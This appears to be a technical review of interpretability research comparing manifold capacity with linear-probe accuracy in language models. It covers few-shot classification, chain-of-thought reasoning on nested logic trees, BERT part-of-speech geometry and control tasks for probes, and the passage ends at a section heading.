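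The nearest-average classifier was also less sensitive to the order of the examples than methods based on label words. When the study tried every order of four examples on Llama 2 with 6.9 billion parameters, the classifier's scores stayed high and varied little. Few-shot prompting's sensitivity to order therefore comes at least partly from how the answer is read out of the model, even when every answer is in the right format. The classifier does have one advantage, because it learns from labelled prompts how the model arranges the categories.

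Kirsanov and colleagues suggest comparing independently trained classifiers with the output layer, but nobody appears to have done this for the five-example runs in which capacity stayed constant and accuracy varied. Scoring those runs with answers restricted to the five names would show how many failures come from format. Training a readout on some of the sentences and testing it on the rest would show how many of the remaining failures better alignment could fix.

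### Other work on in-context geometry

No later study of in-context classification appears to have measured manifold capacity. Polo, Chun and Chung, in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured it during step-by-step reasoning instead. Most other work on prompts uses trained classifiers or distances between hidden states.

The closest parallel is the work of Yang and colleagues, who tested seven Llama and Gemma models on six classification datasets. The categories became separable in the early layers, and their alignment with the output layer improved later. Adding eight examples to a prompt that had none barely changed the trained classifier's score, but the model's own accuracy rose by about 80 per cent. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 again improved alignment but hardly affected separability.

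These results support the emphasis on readout alignment but seem to conflict with the higher capacity that examples produced in Llama 3.1. Capacity and classifier scores can disagree because capacity can keep rising after a classifier scores nearly perfectly. The studies also explain the poor results with meaningless labels differently. Yang and colleagues replaced label words with symbols such as "@" and "#" and attributed the lower accuracy to alignment, whereas in the capacity measurements, letter codes made the last-token clouds less separable.

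*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open-weight models encoded new meanings from the prompt in their hidden states but often failed to apply them to simple tasks. Closed reasoning models, tested only on their behaviour, could not reliably apply new patterns from the prompt either. These failures resemble the results with shuffled names, although the tasks and measures differ.

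In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked two measures missing from the prompting experiments, the critical dimension and the gap between a trained linear probe and the network's own output layer. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. On tasks such as modular addition, the hidden representation improved gradually during the delay, while the output layer was biased towards the training examples. The same two measures could be used across prompts to distinguish changes in representation from changes in readout.

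Training can also produce a gap between separability and the model's answers in larger language models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through 32 checkpoints on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. On both tasks, a probe on the final hidden state reached high accuracy before the model's answers did. But for indirect objects, the probe already had 0.928 accuracy on the untrained model. A high probe score alone therefore does not show that the model has learned the task and only lacks a suitable readout.

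## Step-by-step reasoning: separability that rises and falls between tokens

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model produces intermediate results and uses them later in the same text. Chun and colleagues measured how manifold capacity changes along such a text, comparing successive positions in a model's own answer instead of different layers or prompts. An intermediate result was easy to separate when the model computed it and again when the model used it, but much harder in between.

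### Logic trees and models

The main task is to evaluate a nested logical expression such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))", where "xor" gives True if exactly one of its inputs is True. Each operation is a node in a tree. A tree of depth 5 has 32 constants at the bottom and 31 nodes above them. Of these nodes, 16 combine pairs of constants and the other 15 combine earlier results. Chun and colleagues generated 256 of these expressions, half with the answer True and half with False.

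The prompt specifies the order and layout of the solution. The model restates the problem, then solves the nodes in numerical order, from the bottom of the tree to the top. For each node, it writes a header with the node's number, a line beginning "Logic:" with the operation and its inputs, and a line beginning "Result:" with the value. It ends with a summary of all the results.

Most of the results are for Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small model from Mistral. *Ministral 3* (2026) lists 34 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers for this size. With written reasoning, the model got 254 of the 256 final answers right (99.2 per cent), so almost all the texts in the analysis lead to the right answer. When it had to answer immediately, it got 59 per cent right, not much better than chance, so it needs the written steps.

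Chun and colleagues also used a second task, which presents the reasoning in prose as a question about eligibility, and three other models: Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b. The results from two of these models are weak replications because gpt-oss-20b got 78.1 per cent of final answers right and Qwen2.5 7B only 64.8 per cent. A model could reach 64.8 per cent by solving 30 per cent of the problems and guessing the rest.

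Low accuracy affects the capacity measurement because the labels are the true values of the nodes, not the model's answers. If a model wrongly evaluates a True node as False, the node's vector may end up among the vectors for False while still being labeled True. The clouds then overlap, even if the vectors are perfectly separable by the model's own answers.

### Measuring at fixed points in the text

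The model writes out the answers to the intermediate steps, so separability is trivial at some tokens. Vectors taken at the word "True" or "False" after "Result:" are separable simply because each starts from the embedding of that word. Chun and colleagues therefore took vectors only at the last token of the fixed strings, such as the colon of "Result:", before the model had written the value.

Each of these markers provides 256 vectors, one per problem. All belong to the same token at the same stage of the solution, so the differences between them come from the preceding text. To measure the capacity for node 11, Chun and colleagues group the vectors by the true value of node 11 and apply the cone method. They can regroup the same vectors by the value of node 5, so every marker yields one capacity for each node.

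This precaution keeps a node's value out of the text only until the model writes it. The input values appear even earlier, because the "Logic:" line normally spells them out before the model reaches "Result:". High capacity for the inputs at "Result:" could therefore come partly from reading them in the text, although capacity also rose when Chun and colleagues had the model leave them out. Reading can't explain the later fall in capacity, because the answer is already in the text when the fall happens.

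### One node from start to finish

Chun and colleagues illustrate the time course with node 11 of a 15-node tree of depth 4. Node 11 combines the results of nodes 5 and 6, and its result is an input to node 14. The model solves nodes 12 and 13 between nodes 11 and 14. At layer 20, the capacity for node 11 changes as follows.

| Point in the text | Capacity for the value of node 11 |
|---|---|
| Before node 11 | near the baseline |
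| Header and "Logic:" of node 11 | rises |
| "Result:" of node 11, just before the value | highest peak |
| Nodes 12 and 13 | falls back to near the baseline |
| Node 14, which uses the value | rises again, to a lower peak |

Capacity for the inputs also rises and falls, but at different times. Capacity for node 5, an input to node 11, peaks when the model solves node 5, is low while the model solves nodes 6 to 10, and rises again at node 11. The values of node 11 and its two inputs are therefore all separable while the model works on node 11. The same pattern appears in trees of depth 5 and in averages over all nodes. After each peak, the accuracy of trained probes falls much more slowly than capacity.

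Other studies support the first half of this time course, in which a value becomes readable only as the model reaches it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment on short arithmetic problems, in which probes identified an intermediate answer 50.5 per cent of the time before the written reasoning began and 95 to 100 per cent of the time within it. The new tests found no sign that the model had worked out the answer before the reasoning began, but they were not sensitive enough at those positions to rule it out.

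Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar timing in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations. Across 500 problems with written reasoning, each intermediate number appeared in the residual stream directly before the position where the model wrote it. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to see which tokens they make most likely. This method is best at detecting what the model is about to write, so it could easily miss a value stored in another form.

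### Each token has its own residual stream

The colon after "Result:" in node 11 and the header of node 12 are different tokens, each with its own residual stream, so the fall in capacity after node 11 does not mean that any vector has lost information. The header's stream starts from the embedding of its own token. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), attention is the only link between streams, so information about node 11 must reach the header that way.

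In a left-to-right model, later tokens cannot change earlier streams. The model stores the keys and values that attention computed from those streams in the KV cache, so later positions can still read from them. When capacity for node 11 is low at node 12, the vectors at node 12 don't hold node 11's value in an easily separable form, but the vectors at node 11 are unchanged.

Chun and colleagues describe the value of a solved node as "erased from the residual stream". This can apply only to the streams at later tokens, and even there the value may survive in a form with low capacity. They explain the second peak by proposing that attention retrieves the value from the earlier streams when the model computes the parent node. In support, they report that capacity for an earlier node's value is higher when attention to that node is stronger.

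*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a retrieval mechanism of this kind for stories. The model stores information and an address in the stream of an earlier token. A later token where the information is needed holds a matching pointer, and attention uses the match to bring the information forward. In the logic task, the model could fetch the value of node 11 either from the vectors used to compute it or from the written word ("True" or "False").

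### Where in the network capacity rises and falls

At the header and "Logic:" markers of a node, capacity starts to rise in layers 13 to 15. At "Result:", capacity is higher in all layers and peaks most sharply in the deep ones. After the model moves on to the next node, capacity for the old node is still raised in the early layers, but it drops in layers 13 to 15 and remains low in the layers above.

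The architecture can explain part of this pattern. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attention head in layer 3 can read earlier streams only as they were at layer 3. If the model first computes a value in layer 14, the lower layers at the following positions cannot retrieve it from there. Once the model has written the value as a word, the word's embedding contains it, and attention can pass it on from the first layer. This would explain why the early layers have higher capacity just after the answer. Their smaller rise at "Result:" may come from the "Logic:" line, which has just listed the operation and its input values.

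Chun and colleagues take the order, deep layers first and shallow layers one step later, as confirmation that computation precedes representation. But the same order would appear whenever a model computes a value in its deeper layers and then writes it down, and it is compatible with many accounts of what the model does with the value afterwards.

### Changes over tokens and changes over layers

Untangling usually means a change across layers, as the network transforms one vector step by step. If capacity falls between two layers at the same position, the network has made the category harder to read from that vector, or removed it. Each token, however, has its own vector, and later positions have access to all the earlier text and more. A fall in capacity from one token to the next therefore reflects what attention and the other layers put into the new vector.

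Capacity also changes across the layers at a single marker. Before the model writes the value of node 11, capacity for that value rises in the middle layers, as in ordinary untangling. At the next node, where the value is part of the input, capacity is highest in the early layers and falls with depth. BERT shows the same contrast between masked and unmasked words. In both models, capacity rises when the network has to produce the labelled item at that position and falls when the item is already in the input.

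Brauer and colleagues show how one calculation can be spread over layers or over tokens. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer a system of equations immediately, the intermediate numbers appeared in successive layers at the answer position, whereas with written reasoning they appeared at successive points in the text. The model could also spread the calculation over 25 meaningless dots between the question and the answer. The numbers still appeared in the same order across layers as in the immediate answer, and accuracy rose from 31 to as much as 61 per cent with dots or similar filler.

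Some properties of a reasoning text become steadily easier to separate with depth. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that different steps of mathematical solutions occupy different subspaces, which become more separable in later layers. The label here is the step the model has reached, which stays relevant in every layer. The value of an old node does not stay relevant, so the same layers can separate the current step from other steps while making the old value harder to read.

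### Separating directions

Chun and colleagues also examined which directions separate True from False. For each node and marker, they trained a support vector machine and took the direction perpendicular to its separating plane. They then compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

When the model uses earlier results, the directions that separate their values are nearly the same throughout the tree. One direction separates the values of all left inputs, and another separates the values of all right inputs. The two directions have a slight negative correlation. The model therefore appears to represent its inputs the same way at every step, and Chun and colleagues conclude that it applies one local rule to all the subproblems.

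The directions for a node's own value depend on the marker. At "Logic:", they are similar among the nodes at the bottom of the tree, which combine constants, but mostly orthogonal among the others. At "Result:", all nodes share one direction. The output layer would require this, because the next word is always "True" or "False" and it has one fixed vector for each.

The model encodes a node's value in one direction when it solves the node and in a mostly orthogonal direction when it later uses the value, so a readout that works at one point in the text would fail at the other. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model rotates the value out of its working subspace after each step. But the vectors belong to different tokens, so no vector has to rotate. An attention head applies its own weights to the information it copies from other tokens. A value first encoded along the direction for the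 word "True" can therefore arrive at the parent node along the direction for left inputs.

The shared directions also let us work out the minimum number of dimensions each step needs. The left and right inputs take up two, and if the operation varies from problem to problem, the node's own value needs a third. With the two inputs as coordinates, xor groups the diagonally opposite corners of a square together, and no straight line can separate the two groups, as with the four uses of "back".

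### About ten dimensions

The measured dimensionality is somewhat higher than this minimum. Chun and colleagues estimated it with the participation ratio and with a method based on each point's two nearest neighbours. Both estimates stayed at around 10 throughout the reasoning text, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The researchers attribute the low value to the small number of results that are separable at any one time.

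The experiment's design also makes low dimensionality more likely, because all 256 vectors at a marker come from the same token in nearly identical surroundings. Low dimensionality is common in other settings too. *Reasoning Emerges from Constrained Inference Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations concentrate in low-dimensional regions throughout inference, and that this alone does not make reasoning reliable.

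Even with a participation ratio of 10, a vector could still hold all 31 values. Suppose each value has its own direction, with a variance of 1 for ten of them and 0.01 for the other 21. The participation ratio is then 10.4, yet without noise, a readout along any of the 31 directions would separate True from False perfectly. Low dimensionality therefore can't show that the model has removed the other values, only that a few directions account for most of the variance.

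### Limited room or limited need

Chun and colleagues call their overall interpretation dynamic manifold management. They see the width of the residual stream as a central constraint on reasoning with many intermediate results, because keeping all of them linearly separable would soon use up the available dimensions. They propose that the model instead makes each result separable when it is needed for a computation and compresses it afterwards, while the written text serves as external storage.

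A shortage of dimensions alone is unlikely to be the reason. Thirty-one truth values need only 31 directions, less than 1 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions. Far more directions fit if they may overlap slightly. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates an upper limit of about 40 million nearly orthogonal directions for Llama 2 7B, which has the same width, but cautions that a model may not be able to use them effectively. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store and read out linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

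Interference between values is a better reason to think that room is limited. If the vectors at a marker varied only with the value of node 11, the capacity for that value would be 4. Adding two unrelated truth values at the same strength, each in its own direction, would lower the capacity to 1.24. With 30 unrelated values and 256 problems, it would be below 0.1. Storing old results at full strength makes the current one much harder to separate in a random subspace, even though thousands of dimensions remain unused.

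Whether this matters to the model depends on how later layers read the stream. A readout that points along the direction of node 11 is unaffected by the other 30 values, but some components read only a small part of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of GPT-2, found a three-dimensional subspace that the model uses to index the items of a list. When many items crowded this subspace, the model had trouble copying the right one. A similar bottleneck in Ministral would support Chun and colleagues' interpretation, but GPT-2 is much older and smaller, and the finding concerns lists.

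The simpler alternative is that each position carries mainly the information needed to predict the next token. The word after "Result:" in node 11 depends on the value of node 11, but the token after the header of node 12 does not, so training puts little pressure on the model to bring the value into the header's vector. Capacity would then fall even if the stream had unlimited room.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a related effect in a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered the state of a square better when it affected which moves were legal next. Rofin and colleagues also traced how each part of the training signal contributed to the representation. The part from the immediate next move clearly helped to represent the relevant squares (95 per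 cent interval 2.9 to 12.4 on their scale), but there was no clear evidence that it contributed to representing irrelevant squares (−4.7 to 2.7).

In its strictest form, this alternative cannot explain the early part of the rise, because capacity for node 11 is already increasing at the header and at "Logic:", where the next token doesn't depend on that node's value. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a vector might help with later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position specifically because it will be useful at later positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. The paper's experiments with GPT-2 mostly supported breadcrumbs.

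Rofin and colleagues add a third mechanism, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at "Result:" can also run at "Logic:", where its output isn't needed yet. They also found that features with an unusually high or low influence on future tokens tend to be related to formal domains such as code. Pre-caching may therefore be more common in a logic problem than the results for GPT-2 on ordinary text suggest. With either mechanism, a position can carry information used to predict the next few tokens, so the early rise is compatible with the alternative.

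Testing a tree with only three nodes would help distinguish the two explanations. The model would solve node 1, then node 2, and combine their values in node 3. If limited room causes the fall, the value of node 1 should remain easy to separate while the model solves node 2, because the stream has to hold only three results. If each position carries only the information needed for upcoming tokens, capacity for node 1 should fall at node 2, as it does in a tree with 31 nodes.

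## Capacity compared with probe accuracy

Probe accuracy and manifold capacity both depend on linear separation, but they can show opposite trends for the same activations. In BERT, part-of-speech probes become more accurate across layers where capacity falls. In Ministral's reasoning texts, probes can still recover a solved value when its capacity has dropped almost to the baseline.

### What each number measures

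A probe's accuracy is the share of held-out vectors that a trained classifier labels correctly. It is measured for one labelling, and the classifier can use every dimension of the layer. Capacity is calculated from the number of random dimensions in which a hyperplane can typically separate all the sampled points.

Capacity and probe accuracy differ most when categories are separable by a thin margin. Suppose two True vectors lie at (L, e) and (−L, e), and two False vectors lie at (L, −e) and (−L, −e). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the right label. Multiplying the False vectors by −1 puts all the points at (L, e) and (−L, e), and the angle between these two positions grows with L/e. If L is a tenth of e, N* is 0.56 and the capacity is 3.55. If L is ten times e, N* is 1.44 and the capacity is 1.39. With ten such wide directions instead of one, N* approaches 10.5 and the capacity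 approaches 0.19, although the same readout still labels every vector correctly.

One badly placed vector can have a similar effect. Suppose 256 vectors form two tight clusters, True at one point and False at the opposite point, with a capacity of 4. If one True vector moves almost into the False cluster, so that its signed version is at 179 degrees to the others, the capacity drops to 1.34. A readout that ignores this vector classifies 99.6 per cent of the vectors correctly. Chou and colleagues call capacity an average-case measure. It averages over random projections and dichotomies, but each projection still has to keep every sampled point on its correct side.

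The reasoning study has far fewer vectors (256) than dimensions (4,096), so a classifier could fit even random labels perfectly. A probe must therefore be tested on held-out vectors to determine whether it has learned a real pattern. Capacity avoids this problem because random labels give only the baseline value of 0.016.

### Part of speech in BERT

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) trained linear probes on the same version of BERT and the same corpus that the capacity study later used. The probes' part-of-speech accuracy was 89.99 per cent in the embedding layer, 96.95 per cent in layer 6 and 96.09 per cent in layer 12. Capacity for unmasked parts of speech, by contrast, fell by about two fifths from the embedding layer to the last layer.

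In the larger, 24-layer BERT, probe accuracy peaked at 96.73 per cent in layers 13 and 14 and fell to 92.60 per cent in the last layer. The conflict between probe accuracy and capacity is therefore strongest in the first half of the network.

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* reproduced both trends with support vector machines alone, by varying the share of the data used for training. With 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, accuracy on unmasked words rose with depth. With 10 per cent for training and 90 per cent for testing, it fell with depth, as capacity does. Accuracy on masked words rose with depth under either split. Accuracy here is the share of a tag's own vectors on the correct side of the boundary, so it does not reflect other vectors that the classifier wrongly assigned to the tag.

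The study explains the conflict by proposing that different uses of the same word move apart, which helps a probe, while the vectors across all words become more mixed, which lowers capacity. This fits the probe scores in the embedding layer, where a word has nearly the same vector in every sentence and a probe can do little better than give it one tag. Much of the improvement in later layers must come from words whose tag depends on the context.

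The spread of the word clouds could account for why the size of the training set matters, which the explanation leaves out. A few examples of a word are enough to classify the rest while its cloud is compact, but they become less reliable as the cloud spreads out. A larger training set lets the classifier find the directions that distinguish tags despite this spread, and it can then benefit from the added context. If the study split the same 50 samples per tag that it used for capacity, the small training set had only five vectors per tag, or 165 vectors in 768 dimensions. The classifier can fit any labelling of so few vectors, and its success on the remaining vectors depends heavily on how compact the clouds are, which also affects capacity.

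### Solved values in reasoning texts

Chun and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe, a hard-margin support vector machine and logistic regression, on the same vectors they used to measure capacity. Just before the model writes a node's value, logistic regression predicts that value almost perfectly in all layers. While the model solves the next two nodes, probe accuracy stays above 90 per cent, but capacity drops close to the random baseline. The probe curves are noisier than the capacity curves and show a clear rise and fall only after averaging over nodes.

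Chun and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that high probe accuracy shows the vectors still contain the value, whereas high capacity shows the value is in a form the model can use for its next computation. They compare the fall in capacity to clearing a workspace and archiving old values where they cannot interfere.

If a linear probe recovers a value more than 90 per cent of the time, a later layer can also recover it by reading the same direction. Low capacity alone therefore does not show that the model can't use the value. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so a strong signal and a much weaker one can both give nearly perfect accuracy, while capacity still differs between them.

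A calculation shows that a weaker signal can produce the whole gap. Suppose there are 256 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, half True and half False. Each vector is a signal plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The signal points one way for True and the opposite way for False. A simple probe uses the difference between the average True and False vectors, calculated from 80 per cent of the data.

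| Strength of the signal | Held-out accuracy | N* | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 26 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 100% | 55 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 99% | 81 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 91% | 100 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 50% | 128 | 0.016 |

As the signal strength falls from 10 to 3, capacity drops by two thirds but accuracy drops by only one percentage point. At a strength of 2, the probe is right 91 per cent of the time, while capacity is close to the baseline. The direction of the signal is the same in every row, so this pattern can appear without the model rotating or archiving anything. Real activations are much less evenly spread than this noise, so the values are only illustrative.

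### Accuracy and margin in other models

Other work on probes has found differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how much random noise it takes to push a trained probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. This noise level depends on the margin and on how many directions carry the same information. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") in checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. Their mean accuracy reached about 95 per cent after 4,000 steps of the model's training and barely changed over the next 32,000.

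In absolute units, noise tolerance kept changing during this plateau. But activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed the late layers less. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to the size of the activations, most of the difference between layers disappeared and the later changes flattened out. Capacity does not need this rescaling. A fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that noise tolerance can differ when accuracy is nearly the same. Training on three different sets of texts led to peak accuracies between 74 and 75 per cent, but the average tolerated noise was 5.63 for repeated moral statements and 6.94 and 7.38 for the two sets of ordinary text.

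The probabilities a probe assigns can also reveal weak separation. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a probe on one vision-language model chose the right answer out of four 66 per cent of the time. Its cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the right answer, was 1.307. Always predicting the overall frequencies of the four answers would have scored slightly better, at 1.267. The paper attributes the high cross-entropy to uncertain predictions, although a few very confident mistakes could have the same effect.

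### Tests of readiness

Reusing a probe could help distinguish readiness from a weaker signal. A researcher would train a probe at the "Result:" marker of node 11 and apply it unchanged while the model solves nodes 12 and 13. The old probe should still classify most vectors correctly if the signal has only weakened, but it should fail where a newly trained probe succeeds if the value is now encoded in another direction. The published comparison of directions covers the steps at which the model solves a node and later uses it, but not the steps in between. A failed transfer would not prove that the model archives the value, because attention can re-encode information whenever it copies it to another token.

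Measuring the probe's margin at every marker, relative to the spread of the vectors, could test the difference in strength more directly. If readiness is more than margin, capacity should still help predict the model's errors among nodes with equal margins.

Chun and colleagues report a related correlation in a version of the logic task where the model replaced each "Logic:" line with asterisks, so the text no longer restated the operation or its inputs. When the model reached a parent node, its accuracy on that node tended to be higher when capacity for the input values was higher. But nodes near the root had both lower capacity and lower accuracy, so position in the tree could explain some of the correlation. When the labels are the true values, wrong answers also lower capacity directly. The correlation does not show whether capacity predicts errors better than margin or probe accuracy.

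### Control tasks

Chun and colleagues prefer capacity partly because linear probes can score well on random labels. Hewitt and Liang earlier raised this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tag only by recognising the word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

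They tested ELMo, a 2018 language model based on recurrent networks. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's slightly higher accuracy on real tags may therefore come from its extra flexibility.

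Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate than the one on the first, at 96.6 per cent, but more selective, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. They also found that smaller training sets made part-of-speech probes more selective, since a probe must learn each word's random tag separately, while real grammatical patterns carry over between words.

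Probes can score highly on these random tags because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. When the labels are unrelated to anything the two sets share, accuracy falls to chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) demonstrated this by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a parity task, which depends on whether a count is odd or even, probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent on the shuffled labels, compared with at least 99.97 per cent on the real ones. A held-out test therefore guards against fitting noise in a high-dimensional space. Control tasks instead address the possibility that a probe may predict the label from something else in the vector, such as the word itself.

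Capacity has this second problem too, as the high starting values of single-word tags show. The 2020 study's shuffled labels do not control for it, because the study shuffled labels across individual occurrences, which separated occurrences of the same word as well as those of the same tag. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's would assign whole words to random tags, keep the number of words per tag the same, and measure capacity at every layer. If capacity fell as steeply for the random tags as for the real ones, fading word identity would be enough to explain the decline in BERT.

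Such a control would also have limitations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has only one tag in a control task. The control task is best solved by pure memorisation, so it is a poor match for a real linguistic task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn, and the paper argues that it does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

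### Newer controls for probes

Word-level controls are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as random labels for the inputs, and omits the rule that a word always keeps the same label. Without that rule, the task doesn't test for word identity.

Other recent studies design their controls around whatever in their data could reveal the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a reasoning text would help the model reach the right answer. States from earlier in the text succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes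 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chun and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring capacity at one fixed marker at a time, so position cannot separate True from False.

Surface differences between texts can also reveal the label. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark during training, and compares the probes with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences. The same comparison would be useful for the sentiment sentences in the prompting experiments, because joyful and angry sentences contain different words and a high capacity could partly reflect those words.

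Reblitz-Richardson tested for this kind of dependence with a dataset in which the moral meaning of a sentence depended on a combination of words, as in lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone. The probe was trained on three types of construction and applied to a fourth that shared almost none of the critical words, so one that relied on particular words would fail. Manifold capacity has no equivalent test, because it measures how separable the sampled points are without applying a readout to new ones.

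### Is capacity free of the problems of probes?

Capacity does not depend on some choices that affect probe results, such as regularisation, so two researchers with the same vectors and labels should get the same value, apart from small differences due to random sampling. But high capacity may not carry over to new data. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on data with some random labels. Early in training, capacity for the randomly labelled images stayed near the unstructured baseline of 0.04. After the classifiers had memorised these images, capacity for them rose sharply in the later layers, even though the labels had nothing to do with what the images showed.

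Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring capacity on inputs the network has not seen. Stephenson and colleagues analysed a separate set of test images, and the 2020 study of BERT also used test data. The logic problems in the reasoning study were newly generated, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the peaks. Even with new inputs, the measured capacity describes only the points in the sample. One remedy would be to fit readouts in random subspaces to half of the sample and test them on the other half.

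More training data usually improves a probe's held-out accuracy, but more points per category tend to lower capacity.

Centring the activations also affects capacity and probe accuracy differently, because linear probes normally include a constant term and Chun and colleagues' formula does not. If N* is 4 at a peak, a vector shared by all activations could raise it to 5, which would reduce the capacity from 0.5 to 0.4.

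A capacity near the baseline is also weak evidence that information is missing. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about unsuccessful probes and calculates how strong a signal must be before a negative result is informative. In the calculation with 256 vectors, the weakest nonzero signal gave a capacity of 0.020, while no signal gave 0.016. Shuffling the labels repeatedly would show whether such a difference is larger than expected by chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses a similar procedure for probes and divides each result by the spread of its random controls, because its two types of control differed more in spread than in average.

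## Whether the model uses the separation: causal tests

Manifold capacity and probe accuracy describe a model's activations without changing them. Going from a high capacity to the conclusion that the model relies on the separation takes a chain of four claims:

1. High capacity means that a linear readout could separate the categories.
2. The later parts of the model read the residual stream roughly linearly.
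3. They read it along the directions that separate the categories.
4. The separation therefore contributes to the model's behaviour.

Only the first claim follows from the definition of capacity. The others depend on the particular model, and testing the last two requires experiments that change the activations.

### Random and learned readouts

Projecting a layer onto random directions and then applying a linear readout is equivalent to applying a single linear readout to the full layer. Categories that are separable after the projection are therefore separable before it, so high capacity guarantees that some linear readout of the full layer separates the categories for the sampled points.

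Low capacity doesn't prevent a model from using a category, because capacity assumes random directions, while the model learns its own readouts. Each attention head in the base version of BERT computes 64 weighted sums of the 768 activations. In BERT's last layer, separating a random grouping of the 33 part-of-speech tags takes about 365 random dimensions, so 64 random sums would almost never be enough. With learned weights, a head needs only one sum for any grouping that is separable in the full layer.

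High capacity could matter more for parts of the model that training has not adapted to the category. If 20 random dimensions are enough to separate True from False, almost any 64 random sums will also keep them separable. Learned weights are not random, though, and could discard exactly the directions that separate the two.

### Linear reading

Every part of a transformer layer starts with weighted sums of the rescaled stream. Attention uses them to determine which positions to read and what to copy, and the feed-forward network uses them as inputs to its units. Llama's output layer computes its logits the same way.

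The next steps are nonlinear. Attention multiplies pairs of these sums and converts the results into weights, while each feed-forward unit applies a nonlinear function to its sum. A few such units can compute XOR, which no single linear readout can. Linear separability in the stream makes a category easy to use, but the model can also use categories that are not linearly separable. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their use of capacity assumes the internal steps are mainly linear and could miss nonlinear ones.

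### Silenced text and attention in the reasoning study

When Ministral reaches a parent node in a logic problem, capacity for the values of the node's two inputs rises. This could happen because the model is about to write those values in the "Logic:" line. Chun and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt. In one version, the line names the input nodes without their values, as in "[05] and [06]". In a stricter version, the model replaces the whole expression with 15 asterisks. On the eligibility task, Ministral wrote six asterisks for each group decision and for the final decision, and still got every step of all 256 problems right.

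Capacity for the inputs rose in every version. When the model left out only the values, Chun and colleagues found no significant difference from the normal prompt. They conclude that the separability of the inputs is "functionally necessary to compute the parent's value".

The experiment rules out the explanation that capacity rises only because the model is about to write the values. It does not show that the model needs the separation, because the inputs became separable in every version. Showing that would require runs in which something prevents the separation and the model then fails. Chun and colleagues changed only the prompt, not the activations. Attention could make the values separable at the parent's position as a side effect, while the calculation uses them in another form. The model can also look up the values in the earlier "Result:" lines.

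Chun and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a correlation between attention and capacity. For each parent and child node, they took the largest attention weight from the parent's "Logic:" line to the child's written result, across all heads and token pairs, and compared it with the capacity for the child's value at the end of the "Logic:" line. For direct children, the correlation was 0.723, so attention statistically accounts for about half of the variation in capacity.

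Chun and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to values that are still separable. But they measured capacity at the parent, after attention had brought information there, so stronger attention may instead make a value more separable by copying more of it. Either way, the correlation between attention and capacity doesn't show whether the parent's result depends on the separation. Blocking attention between the two positions would test whether attention carries the value, but it would remove the information along with its separability.

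### Erasing part of speech from BERT

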